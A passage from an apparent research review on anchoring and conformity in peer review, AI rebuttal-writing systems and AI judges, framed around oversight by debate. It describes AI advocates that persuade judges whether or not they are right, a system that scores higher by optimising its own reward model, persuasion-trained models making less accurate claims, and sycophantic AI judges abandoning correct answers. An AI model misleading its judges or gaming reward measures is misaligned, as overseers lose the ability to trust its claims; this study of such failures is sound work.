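If nobody in the experimental group had changed their overall score, the main test of overall scores would have given A = 0.59 with a p-value of 0.058, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. In this sample, the test would therefore have missed even total anchoring.

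The means tell a similar story. The remaining overall gap of 0.13 points has a standard error of 0.29, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.44 to 0.70. The experimental group moved up by 0.39. If the true remaining gap were 0.70, reviewers would have closed only about a third of the distance:

0.39 / (0.39 + 0.70) ≈ 0.36

At the other end of the interval, they went well past the control group.

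The evaluation scores are better evidence. Their initial gap was clearly real (p = 0.0096), and the upper end of the interval for A after revision is 0.59, below the initial value of 0.64. The same calculation with the means suggests that reviewers closed at least about 60% of the gap. Severe anchoring is therefore unlikely on this narrower question, but moderate anchoring is still possible.

The trial was less precise than the researchers had expected. An appendix to *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* estimates that 100 participants would be enough to detect a difference of 0.25 points, based on final scores from ICLR 2022, where the variance among a paper's reviewers averaged 1.53. In the trial the variances were between 2.0 and 2.7, perhaps because the participants came from many subfields with different standards. With variances that large, the standard formula gives an 80%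 chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points, which is more than the whole initial gap.

### Most reviewers changed nothing

Only 15 of the 54 people in the experimental group (28%) changed their overall score. Nine raised it by one point and six by two. This would look like stubbornness in a conference's records, since all 54 had just learned that the paper's main result was about twenty times larger than they had thought.

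But the group needed few changes to match the control average. The initial gap was 0.52 points per person, or 28 points across 54 people, and the 15 reviewers who changed their scores closed 21 of those points. Five more increases of the same average size would have closed the other seven, and about 63% of the group could still have kept their overall scores. A low rate of change therefore doesn't show by itself that reviewers are stubborn.

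One reason is that an overall score combines many judgements. A reviewer who disliked the idea of the tool might still dislike it after learning that it worked. The scale also has only whole points, so a reviewer whose opinion improves slightly may not raise the score. The correction is more visible in the narrower measures: 31 reviewers (57%) edited their comment on the evaluation and 22 (41%) changed the evaluation score, compared with 15 who changed the overall score.

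This affects estimates of h, the probability that a judge accepts a correct claim. Every participant received a valid correction, so counting only higher overall scores as acceptance would put h at 0.28, even though more than half of the group responded to the correction in writing. Overall scores from real conferences could understate h in the same way.

A match between group averages can also hide individual errors, because some reviewers may adjust too little while others adjust too much. Liu looked for signs of this in the comments. Eleven reviewers edited their comment on the evaluation without changing their evaluation score or overall score, and he thought nine of them might be anchored. One had asked whether a rise of 0.02 was meaningful, and deleted the question after seeing the working figure but didn't change the score. Others raised new problems, which seems closer to confirmation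 bias than to anchoring, although they may just have noticed something new on a second reading.

A reviewer's score can also fail to reflect their comments when there is no earlier score to anchor it. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five wrong numbers in papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the scores barely fell. Reviewers, human or AI, may notice a fact but give it little weight.

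### A hint about unconfident reviewers

Reviewers who rated themselves at least "fairly confident" ended up with a mean of 6.00, the same as their counterparts in the control group. The mean for less confident reviewers rose from 5.15 to 5.62, closing a little under half of the gap to their counterparts' mean of 6.15.

This comparison rests on 13 people in each group, its interval for A runs from 0.42 to 0.83, and Liu and colleagues present it as exploratory. If the effect is real, it is worrying, because the people least sure of their judgement would also be the slowest to correct it. But participants rated their confidence after reading the paper. If the weak figure affected how confident some of them felt, the unconfident reviewers in the two groups may not have been similar people. A larger trial could avoid this by measuring expertise before anyone sees the paper.

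### What a real rebuttal would add

The correction in the trial was objective and immediately visible. Participants reloaded a page and saw a better result, so they didn't have to assess an argument or trust anyone. In a real rebuttal, the authors might explain why a missing comparison doesn't matter, and the reviewer would have to decide whether to believe them. The trial provides little evidence about how reviewers handle such explanations.

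The trial also made changing one's mind unusually painless. Blaming a technical fault protected the authors from a penalty, and it meant the reviewers had made no mistake, since they had accurately described what was on their screens. In an ordinary review, someone who overlooked a table in the appendix has to admit the mistake, often in front of co-reviewers and an area chair. Participants in the trial also had no public position to defend. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that concern for their image could make real reviewers more reluctant to change their minds.

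The experimenter also made sure that everyone in the treatment group saw the new evidence, and then asked them to edit their reviews. At conferences, many reviewers never respond to the rebuttal, and some may not read it. The request may have encouraged people to raise their scores, which would hide some anchoring. The control group wasn't asked to edit their reviews and didn't look at the paper again. A better control group would see the working figure from the start, reload the page for some harmless reason and then have the same chance to revise.

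Some features of the experiment may instead have weakened the effect of the correction. Unlike specialists, several participants didn't know what counted as a good improvement in customer ratings, and were as unsure about a rise of 0.42 as they had been about 0.02. The researchers also used only one paper, so the result may depend on its strengths and weaknesses.

For AI oversight, the trial's most important omission is that no participant received a false correction. The trial tested whether reviewers move far enough when they should, which concerns h, but it did not measure f, the probability that they accept a wrong claim. Reviewers who believed everything they were told would have passed easily. To measure f, the researchers could have given some participants an equally confident but false correction to a figure that was right the first time.

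### Related experiments with doctors and AI judges

No one seems to have published a replication of the trial. The closest research on human experts comes from medicine, where early information such as a triage label can influence later diagnoses too much. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. In both cases, though, the person revising the first judgement may not have made it.

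The same is true of a large experiment with AI judges. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight language models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the acceptance threshold of 4. This lowered seven models' ratings by up to 0.71 points.

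It is debatable whether this is anchoring. The models didn't know that the earlier score was random, and a judge who learns that a previous evaluator rejected a text has some reason to be more critical. In a closer look at GPT-4.1 on one text, earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 also had similar effects, although an anchor should pull ratings toward its own value.

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the correct answers were known. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled incorrectly. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when it couldn't see the old label, but only 11.3% when it could. Anyone who uses one AI judge to check another's verdicts should therefore consider hiding the first verdict.

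A model's own earlier answers can also influence its later ones. Armstrong (*Written Once, Read Differently*, 2026) inserted a "yes" or "no" as a model's answer to one question and measured how this shifted its answer to a different question about the same thing. All 22 models showed an effect, but its direction varied. For some questions a "yes" made a second "yes" less likely, and in one model changing the system prompt reversed the usual direction. A test on one AI judge may therefore not predict how another will behave, or even how the same judge will behave with different instructions.

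*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the reviewer's situation. The researchers asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave them advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy. They hid the model's first answer from it in some trials but not others, which is impossible with people because they remember what they chose.

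In the main experiments, Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Showing the model its first answer made it less likely to switch.

However, the model that couldn't see its answer wasn't a better judge. Suppose that a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to

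(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The model should therefore keep its answer. But when the first answer was hidden, the model reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have. A reaction that strong would lower its confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch answers.

When the answer was visible, the two errors partly cancelled out. After opposing advice, the model's confidence in its first answer was on average 0.09 too high, compared with 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden. Something similar could have happened with the human reviewers, if a wish to please the experimenter who had just asked them to revise their scores offset a reluctance to do so. Their average would then have looked right even though neither tendency had anything to do with the paper's quality.

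## Trials that showed reviewers one another's opinions

Randomised experiments show that experts will change their scores after seeing other people's scores, even when nobody gives them a reason. In the clearest experiment, medical researchers changed nearly half of their scores after seeing numbers that the experimenters had made up. At ICML, however, it made no detectable difference which reviewer spoke first. Reviewers in the ACL 2018 records also moved toward their co-reviewers, but this doesn't establish that they were influenced, because the same pattern can arise when reviewers never see another opinion.

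Neither experiment measured whether the revised scores were more accurate. The best evidence on that comes from studies in which separate groups judged the same work. Discussion made members of each group agree more with one another, but agreement between groups barely improved or even fell.

### Invented scores for real proposals

In 2017, Harvard Medical School helped run a competition for ideas about health problems that computational analysis might help solve. The 47 proposals, each up to three pages long, competed for 12 prizes of $500 or $1,000. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues added an experiment to the reviewing, which they describe in *Social Influence among Experts*.

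The reviewers were 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools. They wrote 423 reviews, each with an overall score from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). In 393 of these reviews, the researchers then showed the reviewer their own score next to an invented range, such as "2–5", which they said came from other reviewers of the same proposal. The whole range was either above or below the reviewer's score, and it came without comments or reasons. The reviewer could then revise the score. Reviewers didn't know who the others were, and only the competition's staff could see the changes. The prizes depended on the initial scores, so the invented ones couldn't affect who won.

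Reviewers changed 47.1% of these scores. All but one of the changes went toward the invented range, and about 87% were by a single point. In the remaining 30 reviews, the control group, reviewers saw only their own scores again and had the same chance to edit them, but none did. With so few control reviews, the true rate of changes in this group could be as high as about 10%, but that is still far below 47%.

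This result rules out several explanations that conference records, which have no such control group, leave open. There was no rebuttal, so the authors can't have corrected the reviewers. Regression to the mean should have produced changes in the control group too.

The supposed source of the scores made no difference. Reviewers changed 46.5% of their scores when told that a range of scores came from scientists working in an area like their own, and 47.2% when told that it came from data science researchers. They may have thought both kinds of expertise were relevant to computational medicine, or they may not have paid attention to the label.

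Female reviewers changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than male reviewers. Reviewers in the top tenth by h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work, changed theirs about 26 points less often than those in the bottom half. Neither difference seems to reflect the reviewers' accuracy. As a rough measure of review quality, Teplitskiy and colleagues used the distance between a reviewer's initial score and the average of the proposal's other real scores. Men and women did about equally well on this measure, and it was almost unrelated to h-index. If a group reaches agreement in this way, the members who change their scores least have the most influence on the result, whether or not they are the best judges.

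### Good scores fell more easily than bad scores rose

Reviewers who had given a very good score (7 or 8) lowered it 64% of the time, while those who had given a very bad one (1 or 2) raised it only 24% of the time. But the first group saw only lower ranges and the second saw only higher ones, so the comparison mixes the effect of the range's direction with differences between the reviewers. For scores from 3 to 6, where the range's direction was random, reviewers changed 50.0% of scores in one direction and 47.9% in the other.

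The difference at the extremes could be sensible. A reviewer who gives a 1 may have found a fatal flaw that a reviewer who gives an 8 missed, and the flaw is still there even if everyone else gave higher scores.

At ICLR, by contrast, scores rose more than they fell. The two settings differ in many ways, but if seeing other people's scores leads experts to lower their own at least as readily as raise them, this strengthens the case that authors, not co-reviewers, prompted most of the rises at ICLR.

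*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined this experiment with a second one, for a total of 369 evaluators and 97 projects. The second experiment had 92 evaluators and 50 proposals about the human microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body. The stakes were higher, with five awards of up to $50,000. Evaluators scored proposals from 1 to 9 and then saw an invented range of other evaluators' scores (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9), which the researchers chose without regard to the evaluator's own score. They also had to explain why they had or hadn't changed their scores.

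Across both experiments, evaluators who saw lower scores lowered their own scores by 0.73 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.46. Evaluators who started with the same score could therefore end up about 1.2 points apart because they were shown different made-up scores.

Lane and colleagues had predicted that lower scores would influence reviewers more than higher ones, for three reasons. Scientists associate criticism with expertise, so a low score may seem to come from someone who knows more or read more carefully. Reviewers also get used to looking for faults in finished papers and may do the same with proposals, whose strengths are still uncertain. And they may fear looking too lenient. This last reason is less convincing here because the process was anonymous, although people also like to see themselves as rigorous, even when no one else knows how they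 scored.

The evidence for the asymmetry is weaker when the extreme scores are excluded. Evaluators who gave middle scores could see either a higher or a lower range. Compared with evaluators who saw a range that included their own score, they lowered their scores by 0.63 after seeing a lower range and raised them by 0.56 after seeing a higher one. The standard errors are 0.08 and 0.06, so chance could easily explain the difference. The gap is wider in comparisons of reviews by the same evaluator (0.91 and 0.51), but these estimates are much less precise. Lower scores may well have more influence, but most of the clear difference comes from evaluators who started at one end of the scale.

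### Reasons that came after the number

In the evaluators' explanations, 84.6% of comments from those who saw lower scores were about the proposal itself, such as its design or likely impact. The share was 73.9% among those who saw higher scores and 61.7% among those who saw a range that included their own. The other comments were about things like confidence in one's own judgement or agreement with the other reviewers.

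One evaluator gave a proposal a 5, then lowered the score to 3 after seeing a range of 1–3. The evaluator explained that the applicants hadn't said how they would control for a factor that strongly affects gut bacteria. The criticism may be sound, but the researchers had picked the range at random, so it contained no information about the proposal's flaws. Anyone who read only the comment would conclude that the flaw had led the evaluator to lower the score, when the evaluator had apparently looked for a flaw because of the random range.

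Other evaluators were more candid. One blamed their original score on a lack of expertise and wrote, "Changed to reflect enthusiasm of other reviewers."

A judge's written reasons are therefore weak evidence of what changed the judge's mind. Asking human judges why they accepted an AI advocate's claim may not reliably show whether they were corrected or merely persuaded, because they may give good, specific reasons that they found only after something else had changed their minds.

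Changes of this size can change which proposals win. Lane and colleagues looked at 160 reviews in which the invented range included the real average of the other reviewers' scores. Evaluators lowered their own scores in 25% of these reviews and raised them in 9%. When Lane and colleagues ranked the proposals by the revised scores, only six of the top ten in the first competition and three of the top five in the second kept their places.

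### Were the reviewers being unreasonable?

The reviewers may just have been pooling information, since they believed that the scores came from experts who had read the same proposal. Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education, in *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'* (2019), that it is "generally good to take other opinions into account", but he was concerned that some groups changed their scores more than others with similar expertise.

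A supplement to the first experiment works out how much a reviewer should move. With each score again treated as true quality plus an error, the most accurate combination gives the others' score a weight of

weight on others = (V_own − C) / (V_own + V_others − 2C)

Here V_own and V_others are the variances of the two errors, and C is their covariance, which measures how much the errors tend to go in the same direction. If the two scores are equally reliable, the weight is one half for any value of C, so the reviewer should move halfway.

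On average, the middle of the invented range was 2.75 points from the reviewer's own score, so moving halfway would have meant a change of about 1.4 points. Reviewers actually changed their scores by about half a point on average, counting those who didn't move. By this standard, the experts gave too little weight to the other scores, as Teplitskiy and colleagues also conclude.

The formula doesn't depend on whether other reviewers' scores are higher or lower, so a reviewer who follows it should respond equally to both. Responding more strongly to lower scores would make sense only if they were more reliable, as reviewers may believe if they associate criticism with expertise. Neither experiment could test this belief, because neither measured the proposals' quality independently.

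The experiments therefore show that experts change their scores without being given any argument, but not that the reviewers were irrational or even conforming. The scores they were shown were made up and had no real connection to the proposal, but the reviewers didn't know that and may have treated them as evidence. To isolate conformity, an experimenter could tell some reviewers that the scores were random. Anyone who still moved toward those scores would not be treating them as evidence.

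But a reasonable judge can still be easy to mislead. For scores in the middle of the scale, the range was set higher or lower at random, so it was as likely to lead a reviewer away from the right score as toward it. h and f were therefore about equal for the claim "other experts think your score is too low". An advocate who can convince a judge that other experts share the advocate's view will move the judge just as far whether or not they do.

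### Who speaks first

In real discussions, reviewers exchange arguments. If the first to post has too much influence, whether a paper is accepted may depend on which reviewer that happens to be. Stelmakh and colleagues tested for this influence at ICML 2020, with 2,797 reviewers and the 1,544 papers mentioned earlier.

The trial covered papers with middling average scores on which at least one reviewer leaned toward acceptance and at least one toward rejection. For 755 randomly chosen papers, the conference's organisers emailed the most positive reviewer to ask them to open the discussion, and later asked the most negative reviewer to contribute. For the other 789 papers they reversed the order. They contacted both reviewers because emailing only the first would have made the two groups differ in who took part as well as in who went first. Neither the reviewers nor the area chairs knew about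 the experiment.

Many reviewers did as the organisers asked:

| | Positive reviewer asked first | Negative reviewer asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive reviewer opened | 53% | 9% |
| Most negative reviewer opened | 15% | 59% |
| Opener's average initial score (1–6) | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in average score, all reviewers | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Change in standard deviation of scores | −0.23 | −0.21 |
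| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

If the first speaker had undue influence, ICML should have accepted a larger share of papers from the group in which a reviewer who favored the paper usually spoke first. It accepted a slightly smaller share, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104; 95% interval from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher).

Not everyone followed the request, so this interval understates the possible effect of the opener. The emails raised the share of discussions opened by the most positive reviewer by 44 points and lowered the share opened by the most negative one by the same amount. If the emails affected decisions only by changing who opened, we can estimate the effect of replacing the most negative opener with the most positive one by dividing by 0.44:

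−0.04 / 0.44 ≈ −0.09

Dividing the ends of the interval in the same way gives a range from about −18 to +2 points, so a large advantage for papers whose supporter speaks first is very unlikely. An effect in the opposite direction is still possible. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest it could happen if a critic who has already softened after reading the other reviews opens more positively than expected and the other reviewers follow, but they don't claim to have evidence for this.

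Earlier experiments on group decisions found that the first proposal had a strong influence. In some of them, the first speakers had volunteered, and people who volunteer to speak first may be more assertive throughout the discussion. One experiment compared volunteers with randomly chosen first speakers and found that the randomly chosen ones had much less influence.

After the discussions, area chairs described only 30% of the trial's papers as borderline, so in many cases the opener may have had little chance to affect the decision. However, the discussions may have settled some of the area chairs' doubts before they made this judgement. The trial also compared only the two extreme reviewers as openers, and a moderate one might have a different effect.

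### Why the ICML result doesn't rule out conformity

The trial changed the order in which reviewers spoke. Reviewers in both groups could see one another's reviews and scores when the discussion began, so if seeing the scores moved reviewers toward the average, it did so equally in both groups.

For example, suppose three reviewers give a paper 2, 4 and 5, for an average of about 3.7. Each sees the other scores and moves halfway to that average, purely to fit in. The new scores are about 2.8, 3.8 and 4.3, regardless of who posts first. The scores are closer together, but their average hasn't changed. The same pattern appeared in both groups at ICML, so the trial is compatible with a lot of conformity, as long as reviewers conform to the group as a whole and not to whoever opens the discussion. *The Review Lottery* (2026), a study of noise in ICLR decisions, also interprets the result as mutual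 adjustment rather than everyone following the most vocal reviewer.

Social pressure might also depend on knowing who the others are. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*, hid reviewers' names from one another for a random half of the papers at UAI 2022, a conference on uncertainty in AI. The conference accepted 36.0% of the papers with hidden names and 36.7% of those with visible names. These similar rates are weak evidence about conformity, which can raise some scores and lower others without changing the overall acceptance rate. Anonymity may have led senior reviewers to post more, since they posted 0.49 messages per paper when anonymous and 0.40 when named. Junior reviewers posted about the same number either way.

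Reviewers in the medical experiments moved toward other people's scores without knowing whose they were, so hiding reviewers' names probably wouldn't stop their scores from converging.

### Agreement within groups and between them

Researchers can partly test whether discussion makes scores more accurate, even without knowing the true quality of a paper or proposal, by having separate groups judge the same work. If discussion corrects mistakes, it should bring scores closer together both within each group and between groups.

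In the study of medical care by Hofer and others, 13 physicians wrote 741 reviews of 95 hospital records of patients who had suffered a serious problem such as kidney failure. They first independently rated how far medical care had caused the problem and how good the care had been. They then discussed their differences in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the records again.

The study measured reliability, which can be read here as the share of the variation in ratings that two physicians have in common:

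| | Within pairs, before | Within pairs, after | Between pairs, before | Between pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the problem | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Overall quality of care | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A simple calculation suggests that even the small increase between pairs didn't come from correction.

Take the question of whether care caused the problem. Before discussion, any two physicians had 36% of the variation in common, and partners shared another 10%. The remaining 54% was individual, and much of it was presumably error. Suppose that discussion helped each physician find and remove their own mistakes. To bring agreement within pairs up to 0.71, the individual part would have to shrink from 0.54 to about 0.19:

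0.46 / (0.46 + 0.19) ≈ 0.71

Physicians in different pairs would then agree much more as well:

0.36 / (0.46 + 0.19) ≈ 0.55

If partners corrected no mistakes and each simply moved about a third of the way to the pair's average, agreement within pairs would also rise to 0.71. Agreement between pairs would rise a little too, to about 0.42, because averaging cancels some of the individual errors. The actual figure was 0.40. For the quality of care, the same calculation predicts 0.23 if the physicians corrected their mistakes and 0.16 if they compromised, and the actual figure was 0.17. The calculation is simplified, and the two predictions for quality of care are close together, but compromise fits both results better than correction does.

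### Four panels and the same grant applications

In 2017, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues ran a similar test with larger groups, reported in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health, formed four panels, and gave them an overlapping set of 25 real applications for cancer research. In each panel, three reviewers read an application closely and scored it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The whole panel then discussed the stronger half.

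The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when people agree no more than by chance. Among the three assigned reviewers within a panel, alpha rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.55 after, but between panels it fell from 0.23 to 0.10. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points (p = 0.051).

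Compromise alone wouldn't widen this gap, because it leaves each panel's average unchanged. But some of the increase may be due to how the panels chose what to discuss. A panel discussed an application only if its own initial scores were good, so the panels in this comparison had all started with fairly similar scores. Those scores could spread out again when reviewers rescored the applications, even if the discussion had no influence. Twelve applications are too few to conclude that discussion makes panels disagree more with one another, but there is no sign that it made them agree more.

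Two panels diverged on one application after both started with an average score of 3.0. One panel's average ended at 3.0. In the other panel, the three assigned reviewers each announced a final score of 4. The chair then remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score. Another panel member agreed, and all three reviewers changed their scores, one after another, to a less favorable 5.

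The chair had challenged the reviewers about what a 4 should mean, without pointing out a new flaw. Pier and colleagues call this "score calibration talk" and counted 71 instances across the four panels. It plausibly explains why agreement rose only within panels. Members of a panel agree on how to use the scale, which helps them rank their own applications, but another panel may use it differently.

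Other research supports this. Pier and colleagues describe a Finnish study in which two randomly formed panels reviewed the same 65 applications, and discussion didn't make the scores more reliable. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research grants, is a partial exception. Its reviewers agreed closely after they met, but they had also agreed closely beforehand, so discussion had little to correct.

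In a survey by Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020), *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, reviewers generally rated discussion favourably, including for clarifying differences of opinion. They may be right that it helps them understand why they disagree, even if it doesn't make their scores more reliable.

### What agreement between groups can and can't establish

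When agreement rises within groups but not between them, the rise isn't evidence of correction, because compromise and shared scoring habits produce the same pattern. Reviewers may still have corrected some mistakes. A group may fix some and introduce others, leaving it no closer to other groups than before. Groups may also differ for legitimate reasons. Two panels could both understand an application perfectly and still score it differently because one cares more about originality and the other about feasibility.

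Adding independent reviewers would be a surer way to make scores reliable, because individual errors tend to cancel out in the average. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, which examines 134,000 reviews from four research funders, estimates that the funders would need 8 to 15 reviewers per application for the average score to reach a conventional standard of good reliability. Few funders could manage that many, but a discussion among three reviewers doesn't make up for the missing independent reviews, even if all three end up agreeing.

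If experimenters tested an AI advocate on the same case before two separate panels of human judges, agreement could rise both within and between the panels because the advocate had misled both with the same argument. This was less of a risk in the hospital and grant studies, because no advocate took part in the discussions. Experimenters testing an advocate would need cases to which they already knew the right answer.

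## Rebuttals written by AI and judges that are AI

Researchers have built AI systems that write authors' rebuttals and others that act as reviewers. The systems that write rebuttals learn to sound convincing, and no published measure of their success takes into account whether the criticism they answer was mistaken. AI judges concede too easily. A model accepts more challenges to its answer when someone raises them in conversation than when it compares its answer and the challenger's side by side. It accepts more correct challenges and more wrong ones, but the increase is larger for the wrong ones.

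### An advocate that profiles its reviewer

*Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) describes RebuttalAgent, a language model that answers reviewers' criticisms. The paper treats a rebuttal as a game in which authors have to persuade reviewers whose knowledge and biases they can't observe. RebuttalAgent therefore starts by estimating what the reviewer thinks, an ability psychologists call theory of mind.

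First, a language model splits the review into separate criticisms, and a search step finds the passages of the paper closest in meaning to each one. RebuttalAgent then works in three steps:

1. It profiles the reviewer's overall stance, attitude, main concern and expertise, and classifies the criticism as being about significance, method, experimental rigour or presentation.
2. It writes a short strategy for answering this reviewer on this point.
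3. It writes the reply, using the profile, the strategy and the passages from the paper.

He and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained it on about 70,000 examples written by larger models such as GPT-4.1. They left out criticisms that called for new experiments, so that the system wouldn't learn to invent results. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same criticism and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score is a weighted sum:

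reward = w₁·format + w₂·reasoning + w₃·reply + w₄·variety

A program scores the format. The small model being trained scores its own output on the other three measures: its profile and strategy, its reply, and how far the reply differs from stock phrases. It rates the reply on persuasiveness, clarity and "the correct use of evidence". That last criterion is the closest the training comes to rewarding truth.

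This second stage produced most of the improvement. On a ten-point scale, the average score rose from 7.96 for the original Qwen3-8B to 8.27 after training on examples, and to 9.42 after reinforcement learning. Profiling the reviewer seems to matter less than rewarding replies that the model itself rates as convincing. Removing the reward for the reply lowered the final score to 8.63, and removing the reviewer profile lowered it to 9.04.

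### What the scores measure

The ten-point scores come from a second model, Rebuttal-RM, which He and colleagues trained to imitate human ratings of a reply's attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness. Its scores agreed with human ratings better than GPT-4.1's did. Three experienced researchers also rated replies to 100 criticisms without knowing their source. RebuttalAgent averaged 9.57, against 9.26 for OpenAI's o3 and 8.50 for the original Qwen3-8B.

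A reply corrects a reviewer only if it describes the paper accurately and the criticism is mistaken. Rebuttal-RM is given the passages that the search step selected, so it could mark down a reply that contradicts them. But a reply can quote a table accurately and still not answer the objection. None of the four ratings measures whether the objection was sound, so a well-argued defence of a flawed experiment could score 9.

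One comparison shows that such scores can mislead. He et al. trained another version of the system using Rebuttal-RM's own scores as the reward. This version scored 9.45 from Rebuttal-RM, slightly more than the main version, but only 8.96 from human raters, who gave the main version 9.57. Human ratings of persuasiveness could mislead in the same way if the goal is truth, and a test that relied only on those ratings wouldn't reveal the problem.

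*Defend* (2026), another system for writing rebuttals, has a measure called factual correctness, but it compares the AI's reply with the human author's, using the author's reply as the standard of correctness. If the author was bluffing, a system that repeats the bluff gets full marks.

### Tying claims to evidence

*Paper2Rebuttal* describes a different system, also called RebuttalAgent, that puts more emphasis on honesty. Its designers worried that language models invent experimental results and make promises that authors can't keep, so the system writes a plan that the authors can inspect before it drafts the reply.

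The system works on one criticism at a time. It keeps a condensed version of the paper and restores the original wording of the passages that bear on the criticism. If the paper isn't enough to answer the criticism, as in a dispute about novelty, the system searches for other papers and summarises them. It then writes a plan that links each argument to its evidence, and a checker looks for contradictions between answers and for unsafe promises. When a reviewer asks for a new experiment, the system adds it to a to-do list and leaves a placeholder for the result in the draft. The authors can correct the plan at this point.

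This guards against replies that claim results the authors don't have, but it does less about selective evidence. Suppose a reviewer complains that a method fails on long documents, and the paper has one table where it does well on them and another where it does badly. A reply that links only to the good table is fully traceable, but it still misleads a reviewer who doesn't look for the other one.

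The evaluation doesn't establish how well the safeguards work. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, scored replies from 0 to 5 on nine criteria. The system's average score was 0.38 to 0.57 points higher than that of the same model asked directly for a rebuttal, depending on the model. The largest gains were in how specific the replies were and how many of the criticisms they covered. Scores for evidence support rose by only 0.09 to 0.39.

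When the designers removed the checkers, the score for evidence support stayed at 3.39 and no other score moved by more than 0.06. Either the checkers rarely caught anything important, or the judge failed to detect what got through without them. The designers favour a version of the second explanation for the coverage score, which rose slightly without the checkers. They attribute the rise to longer, more generic replies that looked more complete. They ran every test without human authors, so the results don't include the step at which someone who knows the facts can object.

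### Learning from rebuttals that worked

Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)*, present a system that concentrates on choosing a line of defence. It splits up the review and retrieves relevant paragraphs, much as the other two systems do. A language model that hasn't seen the paper then proposes several ways to answer each criticism. A smaller model called the Planner scores each proposal by how well the retrieved paragraphs seem to support it:

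support = average of M(proposal, paragraphⱼ) over the retrieved paragraphs

M is a small neural network that compares numerical representations of the proposal and a paragraph. If one proposal scores clearly higher than the others, the system bases its reply on that proposal.

In one example, a reviewer points out that a method for hiding images performs much worse than a rival called HiNet. The proposed answers are that the reviewer's metric may be unsuitable, that the method beats HiNet in one setting, and that it does well on a harder task, but not that the reviewer has found a serious weakness. Han and colleagues allow only two kinds of answer, that the reviewer has misunderstood something or that the criticism doesn't undermine the paper's main contribution. They excluded admitting a weakness because language models do that by default, which makes their rebuttals too passive.

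Han and colleagues report that the Planner picks out the line taken in a successful human rebuttal from among five artificial alternatives more than 98% of the time. But a version of the Planner that saw no part of the paper still chose correctly 62% of the time, when guessing would give 17%. Something about the human answers, perhaps their wording or level of detail, must have made them recognisable. The task also measures whether the Planner can recognise what the human rebuttal argued, which may not have been true, rather than whether it can find the best-supported answer.

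The training data raise a more serious problem. The Planner learned only from rebuttals after which the reviewer raised the score, and He and colleagues likewise treated such rebuttals as high quality before scoring them by hand. The two imaginary reviewers described earlier each raised 23 scores out of 100. Of those 23 successful rebuttals, 2 defeated a sound criticism when the reviewer was discerning, compared with 16 when the reviewer couldn't tell good rebuttals from bad. A system trained on the second reviewer's decisions would learn mostly from authors who were wrong. Nobody knows which reviewer is closer to the real ones in these datasets.

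Two AI judges evaluated replies by DRPG and by human authors, but neither had to determine who was right. GPT-4o preferred DRPG's replies in 51% to 76% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote them. The second judge was trained to predict the score a reviewer would give after reading the rebuttal. Its average predictions differed little, at 5.72 after the human replies and between 5.68 and 5.88 after DRPG's.

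Research on political persuasion suggests that making AI more persuasive can make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain, and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate. This doesn't establish that the false claims persuaded people, since a model that makes more claims may run out of accurate ones. Political opinions also have no answer key, so the experiments can't provide h or f. Still, an AI writing a rebuttal could answer every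 criticism with a long list of specific claims, which a judge with little time would struggle to check.

### The same argument in two settings

As judges, language models are fairly good at picking the better of two answers, but they often abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees with it, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tests three hypotheses about this discrepancy: that a model is more likely to accept an argument when it comes as a user's follow-up than when it appears beside the original answer, that giving reasons makes a challenge more effective, and that using casual, personal language does too.

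The researchers gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as logic, medicine and common sense. Each model explained its reasoning and chose an answer. The researchers then challenged it with the answer of another model that had chosen differently. In one case, the question was which fallacy someone commits by responding to an argument with "Yeah, right." The tested model chose "appeal to indignation", and the challenger argued for "horse laugh", which means ridiculing an argument instead of addressing it.

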